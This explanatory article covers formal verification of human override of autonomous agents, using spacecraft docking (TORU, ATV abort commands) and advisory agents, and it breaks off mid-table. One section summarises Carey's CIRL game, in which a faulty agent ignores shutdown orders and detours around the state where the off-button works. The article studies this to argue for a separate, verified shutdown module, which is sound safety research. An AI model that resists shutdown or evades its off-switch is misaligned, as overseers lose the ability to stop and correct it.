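# Verifying Human Override of Autonomous Agents: Advisory Agents and Semi-Autonomous Spacecraft Docking

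## Human override, advisory agents and docking: the basics

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when to do it. People who work with such agents can usually refuse what the agent proposes, interrupt it, or take over the work. Any human act that changes what an agent is doing or about to do is an intervention, and an intervention that replaces or cancels the agent's own decision is an override. Designers count on override as a safeguard, so they need a way to show that it always works and that the system is safe afterwards. Seeing a person press "abort" or turn down a recommendation once does not show this.

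An override that passes a test may still fail later, because something else may have gone wrong by the time it is used again. In September 2012, the cosmonaut Yuri Malenchenko, aboard the International Space Station (ISS), sent the command to undock a European cargo ship. According to CBS News' *European cargo ship undocking aborted*, the command apparently never reached the docking mechanism. The problem was in a control panel, and flight controllers called off further attempts about 45 minutes later. The delay did little harm because the ship was only due to leave. A command to abort an approach also starts at a panel, but it must take effect sooner.

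Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to check how a system can behave, and it offers one way to go beyond testing. In *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams* (2005), Fisher, Pearce and colleagues, computer scientists from Liverpool, Durham and NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed applying it to people and machines working together. They chose advisory agents and semi-autonomous spacecraft docking as two cases of override for future study.

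An advisory agent recommends actions but cannot carry them out unless a person accepts them. One example is a program that proposes a drug dose to a doctor, who can override it by refusing the dose. Verifying this override means checking that no path through the program leads from a refused dose to a delivered one. Such a path could exist, for instance, if the program counts silence as consent.

A semi-autonomous system acts by itself while a person supervises and can take control. In spacecraft docking, an abort is the override that ends a docking attempt. A spacecraft approaching a station keeps moving even after it stops firing its thrusters, so an abort has to send it somewhere clear of the station.

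### How a spacecraft docks, and who can stop it

In a docking, one spacecraft (the chaser) does nearly all the manoeuvring to reach the other (the target). The textbook chapter *Orbital Rendezvous* divides a mission into launch, phasing, homing, closing, final approach and docking. During phasing, the chaser catches up by flying in a lower orbit, where it circles the Earth faster than the target. If the chaser is Δa lower, it gains about 3π·Δa per orbit. At 150 km below the target, it gains roughly 1,400 km per orbit, so a chaser that starts a whole lap behind needs about two days to catch up.

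Homing begins about 50 km from the station and takes the chaser to a holding point a few kilometres away. During closing and final approach, the chaser passes through two safety zones around the ISS. The outer zone is an approach ellipsoid 4 km long. Inside it is a keep-out sphere with a radius of 200 m, where the chaser must stay within a set corridor.

For a supervisor, the main change during the approach is that there is less time to respond. Goodman and Brazzel (2009), in *Rendezvous Integration Complexities of NASA Human Flight Vehicles*, describe how control changed as NASA's crewed ships neared their targets. Far from the target, engineers on the ground computed the engine burns. Once the chaser's own sensors could track the target, the computation moved on board. In the last phase, which for the Space Shuttle began about 2,000 feet (600 m) out, near-continuous control replaced separate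 burns that came tens of minutes or hours apart. People have time to confer about an error made early in the approach, but they may have only a minute or two if it happens close to the station.

Russian Soyuz crew ships and Progress cargo ships normally fly the whole rendezvous automatically, using a radar system called Kurs. The ship sends pulses from several antennas, and its computer works out position, orientation and closing speed from the differences in signal strength. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a Soyuz usually pauses about 150 m from the station, then makes its final approach while mission control in Korolev, near Moscow, monitors it. The ship makes contact at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second.

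The manual backup is TORU, a remote control inside the station. The operator uses one joystick to move the ship and another to turn it, steering by the picture from a camera on the ship's nose. The ship responds with a delay of under a second, which is enough to make a hasty operator overcorrect, so crews learn to use small, deliberate inputs. They train for this on the ground, and Jin (2026), in *Если автоматика подведёт* ("If the automatics fail"), reports a session in which two cosmonauts each flew four manual approaches to different ports of the station.

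Most of the time the operator only watches. When a Progress cargo ship arrived in September 2026, two cosmonauts stood by at the remote controls but did not need them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Russian Progress cargo ship arrives at International Space Station* (2026). NASA's *Cosmonauts Sergey Ryzhikov and Alexey Zubritsky monitor the arrival of the Progress* (2025) shows the same arrangement a year earlier. The crew followed the ship by video and telemetry, and a manual docking was possible "though unlikely".

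The crew had needed the backup six months before that September arrival. After Progress MS-33 launched in March 2026, one of its two Kurs antennas did not deploy, as NASA reported while the ship was on its way. Zak, in *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS*, records that the crew guided it in with TORU on 24 March. The station's commander, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, described the sequence in TASS's *Командир МКС рассказал, как прошла ручная стыковка корабля «Прогресс» со станцией* (2026). The ship approached automatically and hovered at 180 m, mission control gave permission to take over, and Kud-Sverchkov flew the rest of the way.

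Engineers use "authority" to mean whose commands reach the thrusters, and "handover" to mean the passing of authority from one side to the other. This handover was about as easy as one can be, with a stationary ship and two days' warning. In February 2021, a communication fault led a cosmonaut to take over another Progress only 20 m out. An uncrewed Soyuz that failed to lock on to its port in August 2019 had no TORU, so the crew could not steer it in and the attempt was aborted. Manual control has its own dangers, as a 1997 collision at the Mir station showed.

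Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a retired 20-tonne cargo ship, gave the crew a narrower power to stop it but not fly it. ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005) contrasts this with Soyuz and Progress, where a crew copes with malfunctions by taking over. For the ATV, the crew had four commands: HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE and ABORT. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* explains when to use them. From about 250 m, the astronauts checked the ship on a video screen, and controllers in Toulouse sent it on to the station only after the astronauts had agreed. If something failed while the ship was more than 20 m away, the crew's main task was to tell the ground, where controllers had more data. Inside 20 m, the crew could send the ship away themselves with ESCAPE. Either the crew or the controllers could stop the approach, even if the other saw nothing wrong.

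ABORT had the same effect as ESCAPE, so both are aborts in the general sense, but ABORT ran on separate computers, software, batteries, sensors and thrusters. They shared only the propellant. The crew's way of judging the approach could be just as independent, and much simpler. ESA's *Doing what ATV does best* (2014) describes the astronaut Alexander Gerst checking the ship's speed by holding a plastic ruler against the screen.

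The ATV had to stay safe after any two failures, and its designers could meet this requirement without the crew. ESA justified the crew's commands as extra assurance against failures that the safety analysis might have missed. This is a sensible reason to have an override, but it makes the override hard to verify, because a proof covers only situations that someone has thought to describe.

### Checking every case

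The glossary of *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft* defines a collision avoidance manoeuvre as a fixed boost that moves the chaser safely away "for all approach conditions". Verification is needed to show that a manoeuvre is safe under all of these conditions, because flights and simulations can test only some of them.

Formal verification replaces the real system with a model made up of states and transitions. A state gives the value, at one moment, of everything the modeller chose to track, such as the phase of the approach and whether the abort button is down. A transition is a permitted step from one state to another, and a run is a sequence of such steps. A property is an exact statement that every run should satisfy.

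Model checking automatically examines every reachable state of a model to see whether a property holds. If it does not, the program returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the property, which engineers can replay. Large models are hard to check because each new variable multiplies the number of states.

Theorem proving uses rules of logic to derive the property from a description of the system, and a computer checks each step. It can cover infinitely many states, such as every distance and speed within some range, but it usually needs a skilled person to guide the proof.

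In runtime monitoring, a separate program checks the real system while it operates and raises an alarm if a property fails. This method doesn't need a complete model of the system, but it covers only the run that takes place, and the alarm may come too late to help.

Verifiers state properties about time in temporal logic, a formal language for saying that something holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Four operators are enough to express many such properties.

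| Operator | Meaning | Docking example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and in every later state | G ¬collision: the craft never hits the station |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or in some later state | F docked: sooner or later the craft docks |
| X p (next) | p holds in the next state | abort → X retreat: if the crew commands an abort now, the craft is retreating one step later |
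| p W q (unless) | p holds until q does, or for ever if q never does | hold W go: the craft stays at its holding point unless the ground sends "go" |

(The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then".)

The choice of temporal operator affects how soon the craft must retreat after an abort command. "Abort → F retreat" only requires it to retreat eventually, so a craft that retreats an hour later satisfies the formula. "Abort → X retreat" is stricter because it requires retreat at the next step, though how strict depends on how much real time one step of the model represents.

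A toy model of docking tracks the craft's phase (hold, approach, docked, retreat or away), whether the abort button is pressed, and whether the radio link is up, giving 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. The property to check is G((approach ∧ abort) → X retreat), which means that whenever the button is pressed during an approach, the craft must be retreating in the next state. A model checker finds a run that violates this property. Ground control sends "go", the craft starts its approach, the link drops, and the crew presses the button, but in the next state the craft is still approaching.

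The modeller can respond by weakening the property so that it requires a retreat only while the link is up, but someone must then show by other means that the link is reliable. Alternatively, the designer can change the craft so that it retreats by itself whenever the link drops during an approach. A reader told only that "the abort property holds" cannot tell which change was made.

### Agents whose reasons are open to inspection

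A model with twenty states is easy to check, but the software that makes a real craft's decisions is much larger, and how far anyone can check it depends on how its programmers built it. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) point out that neural networks and complex control systems can act autonomously, but the reasons for their actions are opaque. They prefer to put the important choices into a separate component called a BDI agent, which programmers write in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The program stores all three as entries in lists, although their names come from psychology.

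Such an agent runs on explicit rules. A docking rule might tell the agent to move closer if its goal is to dock and it believes that it is inside the corridor, that the ground has sent "go" and that nobody has commanded an abort. When the agent moves closer, an engineer can look up which rule fired and which beliefs triggered it. The rules usually depend on yes-or-no facts, such as whether the spacecraft is inside the corridor, rather than exact sensor readings, which keeps the number of cases small enough for a model checker to handle. Fisher, Dennis and Webster model-check the agent's actual program, so they don't have to build a simplified model of the agent first. They leave the continuous steering to mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware to physical tests.

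Verifiers can then combine temporal operators with statements about what the agent believes and intends. With B for "believes" and I for "intends", the formula G(B abort → X I retreat) means that whenever the agent believes the crew has commanded an abort, it next intends to retreat. This property is worth proving, but a crew would want more, because it guarantees nothing when a button press fails to produce that belief, which is the kind of failure Malenchenko ran into. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its overall effects.

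### The astronaut and the robot

In the override example from Fisher and colleagues' 2005 paper, a robot on Mars has orders from the ground team to take panoramic pictures at two places, l1 and l2. An astronaut working nearby, who may interrupt the robot at any time, tells it to take a panorama at a third place, l3, instead. The paper lists in words the properties one would like to prove, which can be written in the operators above roughly as follows.

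- G(interrupt → X ¬old_task): the robot drops its original task as soon as the astronaut asks for something else.
- G(new_picture → at_l3): it takes the requested picture at l3 and nowhere else.
- G(resume → X old_task): it goes back to the original task when the astronaut tells it to.
- F picture1 ∧ F picture2 ∧ F picture3: all three pictures exist in the end.

The first three formulas concern only the robot's conduct, but the fourth also depends on the astronaut. If the astronaut interrupts the robot before it reaches l1 and never tells it to resume, a perfectly obedient robot never takes the first picture, and the formula fails. To prove the formula, the verifier has to assume that every interruption eventually ends, written G(interrupt → F resume). This is not enough, because an astronaut who interrupts again right after each "resume" can keep the robot from ever finishing. The verifier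 therefore also has to assume that the astronaut leaves the robot alone for long enough to finish.

Fisher and colleagues saw that the model would have to include the person. They already had tools that translated programs in AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents, into a form that existing model checkers could read. To model people, they chose Brahms, a language for simulating how people work, in which each simulated person has beliefs and carries out activities when those beliefs meet set conditions. They planned to translate Brahms descriptions into AgentSpeak, or directly into a model checker's input, and then check people and robots together. They describe this plan but do not report a finished check of any team. They also list three obstacles: people do not communicate by fixed protocols as software agents do, an accurate description of teamwork is hard to write, and checking becomes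 infeasible beyond some level of complexity.

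## How an override is represented in a model

The astronaut who sends the Mars robot to l3 changes its goal. If a cosmonaut takes over a Progress spacecraft, the goal is still to dock, but authority over the thrusters changes. A modeller has to represent these two overrides as changes to different variables.

A person can change the goal, the authority, or the pending action, which the agent has chosen but not yet carried out. They can also end the run early.

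### What each kind of override changes

| Human act | Change in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing advice | Deletes the pending action | A doctor turns down a proposed dose |
| Withholding approval | None: the pending action stays pending | The ground does not send "go", and the craft stays at its holding point |
| Vetoing | Deletes the pending action before a deadline | The craft announces that it will leave in 60 seconds, and the crew cancels |
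| Interrupting | Stops the current action and suspends the goal | The crew halts an approach and later lets it continue |
| Re-tasking | Replaces the goal | The crew sends the craft to a different port |
| Taking over | Moves authority from agent to person | A cosmonaut flies a Progress by remote control |
| Aborting | Stops the current action and makes getting clear the new goal | The crew sends the craft away from the station |
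| Shutting down | Ends the agent's run | An operator switches off the docking computer |

A model of shutdown still needs states for a craft that drifts with nobody in control.

An approval requirement and a veto differ in what the craft does when it receives no response, though they can look the same on a console, with one proposal and one button beneath it. If the radio link drops, a craft that needs approval does not proceed, while a craft subject only to veto continues unsupervised. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes a hypothetical docking test that requires approval at every phase. The chaser computes its next action and requests permission from spacecraft operators before taking it.

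Programmers of software agents face the same choice. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents built on large language models, lists three common designs: the agent pauses for approval before each consequential action, a person reviews the result afterwards, or the agent runs alone and asks only when it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible step. Reviewing afterwards suits an unsent draft but not a thruster firing, because the firing can't be undone.

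*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested a robot-control framework with and without an approval gate. With the gate, the framework blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval; without it, all of them went through. A random draw stood in for the person's decision, so the experiment shows that the gate is in the right place but does not test the judgement of the people who will use it.

Advising and asking for authorization also differ in who acts next. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) splits a decision into three stages: the agent proposes an action, the person evaluates it, and the result determines which action is executed. When the agent only advises, the person acts either way, taking the advised action after accepting it or a different one after refusing. When the agent asks for authorization, it carries out an approved action itself, and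 a refusal passes control to the person. The paper adds a separate outcome, recovery, for exchanges that break down, for instance because the person is not paying attention, so that a model can represent a refusal and a lack of response differently.

The same screen can also offer both re-tasking and taking over. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes a satellite supervisor who picks which trained agent flies the craft, sets safety limits on that agent, and can override it with scripted commands if it performs unacceptably. A scripted command takes authority away from the software, whereas picking another agent does not.

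### How long an override lasts

The table does not record when an override takes effect or ends. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines an intervention as an ad hoc change, made through unplanned human control, that applies only for a certain time or to a limited part of the process. An emergency stop does not qualify because it shuts the system down and someone has to restart it. A reconfiguration does not qualify either, because it changes the system permanently. For example, turning the knob on an office coffee machine is an intervention if it affects only the current cup, but a reconfiguration if it also changes later ones.

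Herrmann uses lorries as an example to argue for a time limit. Some drivers switch off the automatic brake assistant where cars join the motorway close in front of them, because it brakes when they do not want it to, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would remove that risk. In docking, the same timer would be a hazard, because the computer could resume control before a cosmonaut who took over at 20 m from the station wanted it to. Herrmann also allows an event to end an intervention, so the definition can cover docking if the modeller names the event. For a takeover, the obvious event is the person's decision to hand back control.

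A standing instruction is harder to classify. Before the approach, for example, the crew might tell the craft to retreat if it closes faster than a set speed. This instruction is planned and may have no effect for hours. Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by mental effort, from pausing a process to steering several interdependent ones. The levels come from analysis, not experiments. Level 5 covers changes to the rules for a future period, such as cutting back a watering system for some days. So an intervention need not take effect at once, and "unplanned" can only mean that it was not part of the system's normal schedule. An instruction with no expiry, however, is a reconfiguration.

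A late approval also fails the definition, but for a different reason. The ground's "go" is a scheduled step, so giving it is ordinary operation. Herrmann's lowest level for case-by-case decisions is rejection until new information arrives or a deadline passes. That covers the delay but not the approval that ends it. The delay can still do harm. For example, the craft might ask at noon to leave its holding point, and the crew might hesitate and approve ten minutes later, when another ship is in the way. The model will let the craft leave unless each approval identifies the request it answers and expires after a set time.

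The definition fits aborts worst. An abort ends the current docking attempt, although the craft may try again later, so it is closer to an emergency stop than to an intervention. Because a safety model cannot leave aborts out, it is better to count any human act that changes the agent's course as an override, and to record when each one starts, what it applies to and what ends it.

### A docking model with forty combinations

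The twenty-state docking model had no place for a person who takes the controls. A slightly larger one leaves out the radio link and adds authority. It has four variables:

- phase: hold, approach, docked, retreat or away
- authority: agent or person
- override button: up or down
- phase-complete signal: off or on

This gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations. The signal comes on when the current phase is complete: in hold, when the ground has sent "go", and in approach, when the latches have closed. The button and the signal are inputs, so each can take either of its two values at any step, whatever the agent does. A quick press lasts one step. Phase and authority follow rules, which the program checks in order, using the first that applies.

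| Rule | Applies when | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take over | Authority is with the agent and the button is down | Authority passes to the person; the phase stays the same |
| 2. Next phase | Authority is with the agent, the signal is on, and the phase is hold, approach or retreat | Hold becomes approach, approach becomes docked, retreat becomes away |
| 3. Carry on | Authority is with the agent and neither rule above applies | Nothing changes |
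| 4. Manual flight | Authority is with the person | The person chooses |

Under rule 4, when the craft is in hold, a person can wait, start an approach, retreat, or hand authority back to the agent. During an approach, they can continue, return to hold, or retreat, and they can dock once the signal is on. A retreat continues until the signal comes on, and then the craft is away. Once the craft is docked or away, it stays in that state.

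The model starts in hold with the agent in charge and can reach 32 of the 40 combinations. It cannot reach the other eight, in which the agent is in charge of a craft that is retreating or away, because the agent never starts a retreat and the person can hand back authority only in hold. Rule 1 would model the ATV's ESCAPE command instead of a takeover if it changed the phase to retreat and left authority with the agent.

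If rules 1 and 2 are swapped, the program can miss an override. This happens if the craft is in hold and a crew member who has noticed something wrong presses the button in the same step that the ground's "go" arrives. The program handles phase completion first, moves the craft to approach and finishes the step. By the next step the button is up again, so the program never handles the press. The craft then closes on the station under the agent's authority while the crew member thinks they have control.

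Swapping the rules changes the behavior in only two reachable combinations, hold and approach, each with the agent in charge, the button down and the signal on. If a phase lasts 600 steps, a tester who presses the button at a random step has a 1 in 600 chance of hitting the one that matters. A model checker visits both combinations every time. Restoring the order of the rules fixes the fault. A button that stays down until the program has acted on it also keeps the press from being lost, but the person then gets control at least one step late, when the craft is already on its way.

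### A parallel model of an advisory agent

The advisory model needs three variables. Advice is absent or given. The person's choice is open, accept or refuse. Execution is nothing yet, the advised action, or an action of the person's own. The rules are short:

1. If there is no advice, the agent may give some.
2. If there is advice and the choice is open, the person may accept, refuse or leave it open.
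3. After an acceptance, the advised action follows.
4. After a refusal, the person does something else or nothing.

Only six of the 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations can occur. Two of the others would mean a broken override, because the advised action happens after a refusal or while the choice is still open. If a designer adds a rule that treats ten minutes of silence as acceptance, the second becomes possible.

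A model has to record whose action was executed as well as which action it was. For example, a doctor may reject a program's recommendation of 5 mg, check the chart, and then give 5 mg after all. If the model recorded only the dose, the override would wrongly appear to have failed.

Most advisory agents give advice more than once, so a fuller model needs a rule that starts a new round. If that rule replaces the advice but does not reset the choice to open, the doctor's acceptance of the morning dose also releases the evening one. The late approval in docking involves the same error, because the system applies the approval to the wrong request.

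Rule 2 leaves the person free to choose, and a verifier has to follow every branch. Shekhar and colleagues aim to plan good advice, so they give acceptance a probability instead. In their example, a robot advises a person to cross a bridge, which is a disadvantage at first but brings a benefit later. The outcome is worth about 132 if the person accepts and 16.6 if they refuse, against 120 if the robot acts alone. Advising is therefore better only if the person accepts at least 90% of the time. Such averages help a designer choose between an agent that advises and one that acts. They cannot show that refusal works, because a path from a refused dose to a delivered one is a fault however rarely the doctor refuses.

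In the docking model, the agent's plan goes ahead unless someone acts, so a lost button press removes the safeguard. In the advisory model, a person must act before the plan can go ahead, so a lost message only blocks it, which is harmless as long as the patient can wait.

### Overrides inside the agent's reasoning

Neither model specifies which part of the software applies the override. The agent's own reasoning could do it. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) describes how this could work, using four operations. Dropping a goal stops work on it. Aborting also runs a clean-up procedure afterwards. Suspending allows a clean-up too but keeps the goal for later, and resuming restarts it with any preparation needed.

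In one example, an assistant program helps an office worker, Alice, submit a paper to a conference. When Alice suspends the task, the program tells her manager that she no longer needs clearance to publish. When she resumes, it asks for clearance again. When she aborts because she cannot travel, it cancels both the request and the paper's registration number. This clean-up matters even more in orbit, because a craft that only drops its docking goal keeps coasting towards the station. The clean-up in that case is a burn that sends the craft away.

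Harland and colleagues place these operations ahead of the agent's normal cycle of choosing and executing plans, just as rule 1 comes before rule 2 in the docking model. An abort still takes time, because a goal has to wait for its subgoals to finish their own clean-up. Before resuming a goal, the agent reconsiders whether the goal still makes sense. The formula for the Mars robot, G(resume → X old_task), would therefore fail for this kind of agent. Harland and colleagues demonstrate the operations in a prototype but do not prove any properties of them.

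An agent can respond to a command only if it is still running its rules when the command arrives. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), most BDI languages either freeze the agent until an action ends or leave the programmer to track the action's progress. If a spacecraft's agent freezes during a two-minute burn, it cannot react to an abort command until the burn ends. One remedy is to give every lengthy action its own conditions for success, failure and abort, which the agent checks while the action runs.

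The person also needs to know what happened to a goal. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) added a visible status for each task (pending, active, success or failure) to a BDI language in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*. In the original language, a finished task disappears from the agent's list whether it succeeded or failed. They model-checked an example in which a drone fetches objects, and all the properties held in the 44-state model. None of the four statuses marks a task that a person cancelled, so a model of override would need a fifth.

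### A separate module that can stop the agent

An override that is part of the agent's reasoning works only if that reasoning is sound, and people often use an override because it isn't. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows the problem with a small game. CIRL is a theory of agents that learn what a person wants from the person's actions. Researchers had previously argued that such an agent would have an incentive to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence about what the person wants.

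Carey gives the agent a one in ten chance of a programming error, a wrong sign in the function that scores outcomes. In half of the faulty cases, the agent scores an action that loses the person 50 points as a gain of 54, so it takes the action and ignores any order to shut down. This happens in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 points per game. The person can win at most 2 points, so they lose on average however they play. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown command regardless of its calculations, the person can earn 1 point when the agent works and 0 when it does not, or 0.9 on average.

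That gain disappears if the agent can avoid the state in which the button works. A faulty agent takes a detour around that state, and the average loss is 2.5 again. Carey considers rewarding the agent for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even a sound agent shuts down and achieves nothing. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned works if the detour leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if the agent gains even slightly from the detour.

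Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module, ideally with rigorously verified code, that detects the shutdown command and works even if the programmers made large errors elsewhere. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Incentives hardly matter for a docking computer that follows fixed rules, because it does not search for ways to avoid shutdown. But every command must still pass through the module, because the module cannot stop a thruster command that takes another route.

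*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a robot with this kind of layout, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini that carries out inspections in a nuclear environment. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. Standard, unverified navigation software drives the robot. Beside it runs a safety system, a BDI agent whose only plan is to stop the robot if an obstacle is too close. The requirement is to stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A short program between the navigation software and the wheels passes on velocity commands unchanged until the safety agent requests a stop, and then replaces them with zero. A laser sensor triggers the stop, but a button pressed by a person could replace the sensor without changing the rest of the system.

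The team verified the two new parts separately. A model checker confirmed that whenever the safety agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The team modelled the intermediate program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the program sends only zero velocities while a stop request stands and otherwise changes nothing. In a simulated waste store, the safety agent stopped the robot repeatedly, even after the team adjusted the navigation software to keep clear of unsafe areas. In a laboratory, the team moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes during driving, and the robot stopped every time.

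The tests are encouraging, but the proof is weaker than the requirement. The formula replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because the model checker supports neither the "next" operator nor explicit times. The agent's plan also adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the stop command, without measuring the speed, so the formula would hold even if the robot's brakes had failed. The safety system is less separate than the ATV's ABORT was, because it shares a computer and a laser sensor with the navigation software. Benjumea and colleagues present their robot as a proof of concept and intend to separate the two systems.

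How the stop ends also matters. In the Dafny model, it lasts until a message withdraws it. On the robot, as Benjumea and colleagues describe it, normal driving resumes once no new stop signals arrive. If the safety agent crashed during a stop, the robot they describe would therefore start driving again, while the one in the model would stay still.

A docking craft could not use the same module, because the craft keeps moving at zero thrust. Its module has to command a retreat, which requires the station's position, and each piece of information the module uses makes it larger and harder to verify.

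A separate module also suits only some kinds of override. It can stop the agent, abort or transfer authority, but it cannot re-task the agent or revive a suspended goal, because the goals are inside the agent's reasoning. A craft that allows all of these overrides needs both a separate module and override handling in the agent's reasoning, and the two must be consistent. If the module takes authority away while "dock" is still an active goal, the agent may resume the approach when authority returns, whatever the person intended. The docking model guards against this by letting the person hand back authority only in hold, where the agent cannot start an approach until the ground sends "go".

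## The properties an override check should establish

General descriptions of override often combine several requirements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. A design can satisfy the requirement that the override be available "at any point" without ensuring that what happens afterwards is safe, or the reverse. A verifier therefore has to split such a definition into separate properties and write each one as a formula.

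Six properties cover most of what a crew needs from a takeover. In the formulas, "press" means the override button is down, and "human" means the person has authority. F≤k p means p holds now or within the next k steps. ⟨⟨person⟩⟩ means the person can bring about what follows, no matter what anyone or anything else does. An outer G means the rest of the formula holds at every step of every run.

| Property | Formula | Holds for | Fails for |
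|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: the person can always gain authority | G ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F human | A craft with a takeover button that works in every phase | A craft that switches to manual only after its own software confirms |
| Obedience within k steps: a press transfers authority in time | G(press → F≤k human) | A craft that reads the button first at every step | A craft that reads the button only between burns, if a burn lasts longer than k steps |
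| Persistence: authority stays with the person until they release it | G(human → (human W release)) | A craft that resumes only on the person's command | A craft that resumes after a minute without joystick input |
| Exclusive authority: the thrusters never receive commands from two sources | G ¬(agent_command ∧ person_command) | A craft with a switch that passes on one source at a time | A craft whose computer finishes its burn after the joystick goes live |
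| Visibility: the display shows every change of authority, at most one step late | G F≤1 display_correct | A craft whose "manual" lamp follows the authority switch | A craft whose "manual" lamp follows the button |
| Safety after override: a person who takes over can still avoid a collision | G(override → ⟨⟨person⟩⟩G ¬collision) | A craft that stops at a safe distance before the handover | A craft that hands over when it is too close and too fast to stop |

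### What a person can enforce

The temporal operators introduced earlier cannot express availability. Requiring F human on every run would force the person to take over in every docking, even when nothing had gone wrong. Branching-time logic distinguishes "some run" (E) from "all runs" (A), so it can require that from every state at least one run leads to human authority, written AG EF human. This requirement is too weak, because a craft that switches to manual only after its own software confirms would satisfy it. Such a craft passes if the software confirms on one run, even if it never does on the others.

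Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) avoids this by treating the system as a game. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines the game so that every player chooses a move at each step, and the moves together determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩p is true if the players in group A have a strategy that makes p true however the other players move. If A contains all the players, the formula means that p is true on some run, and if A is empty, it means that p is true on all runs.

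Alur and colleagues call the weaker claim "collaborative possibility" and the stronger one "adversarial possibility". Their example is a computer with several processors, where no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. An earlier check had shown only that a processor could read and write if all the others cooperated. The ATL formula is true only if the processor can get access whatever the others do. In a docking, the crew likewise need to be able to override the agent whatever it does.

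The same notation can express security properties. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) observe in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* that many of these properties amount to unauthorised users being unable to compromise a system. An override gives access to the controls, so a verifier should also check that an outsider has no strategy for using it.

The group inside the brackets shows what a proof assumes. For an operator on the ground, G ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F human fails because the radio link counts as an opponent and could stay down forever. G ⟨⟨person, link⟩⟩F human can hold, and the formula shows that the proof relies on the link.

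Checking such formulas is practical. For ATL, Alur and colleagues give a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool for ATL*, a richer version of the logic in which temporal operators can be nested freely. The tool took less than an hour and a half on a test system with more than three million states, in which every run ends, as a docking attempt does. A version that listed the states one by one took over 27 hours on nearly half a million states.

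A harder problem is that standard ATL lets a strategy depend on the entire state, including parts the person cannot see. Suppose two computers take turns flying a craft, each with its own takeover button, and pressing the wrong button locks the panel. The availability formula holds because pressing the active computer's button is a winning strategy, but a crew that cannot tell which computer is active has to guess which button to press.

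Requiring players to act only on what they can observe makes the checking problem undecidable in general, as Alur and colleagues show, so no program can settle every case. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli work around this in a model of two defenders protecting five servers against an attacker. They let a defender take an action only if the evidence it has collected justifies it. A docking model could similarly let the crew press a button only when their display gives them a reason to. Even then, the strategy might be too complicated for a person to follow under pressure.

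### How soon is "eventually"?

Like the earlier formula "abort → F retreat", G(press → F human) sets no deadline. A craft would satisfy it even if it responded one step after the first press, two steps after the second, and so on without limit. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out that formulas with a plain "eventually" cannot bound the wait.

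In a finite model, the number of states limits the delay. A run with more steps than the model has states must repeat a state, so it contains a loop. If the person could wait that long for authority, the craft could repeat the loop forever without handing over control, and the formula would fail. In the docking model with 40 combinations, a proof of G(press → F human) therefore guarantees that the person gets authority within 40 steps. For software with a million states, the same argument gives a limit of a million steps, which is too long to be useful.

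Even this limit disappears if the proof assumes only that some part of the system acts "sooner or later". The task that reads the button usually shares a processor with other tasks, and a scheduler decides which runs next. If the verifier assumes only that the scheduler eventually runs the button task, the scheduler may pass over it any number of times before running it. To guarantee a bounded response, the verifier also needs a bound on how long the scheduler can delay the task.

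It is better to put the takeover deadline in the formula. An example in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) requires every request in the first five time units to be acknowledged within ten. In docking, the limit depends on the time left before contact. At 0.3 metres per second, a craft 20 m from the station makes contact in about 67 seconds. The takeover must take only a small part of that time, because the person still has to decide what to do and the thrusters have to change the craft's course.

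A designer who sets a deadline must also decide what happens to an action already under way. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the question of whether a software agent should abort at once or finish its current step when a user interrupts. If a spacecraft has to finish a two-minute burn before it responds, k has to cover two minutes.

### Tracing and repairing the lost button press

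With its rules in their original order, the docking model satisfies G(press → F≤1 human), which means every press gives the person authority by the next step.

If the first two rules are swapped, the program checks phase completion before the button and violates the formula. A model checker can return the lost button press as a counterexample.

| Step | Phase | Authority | Button | Phase-complete signal | What the program does |
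|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hold | agent | up | off | Carries on |
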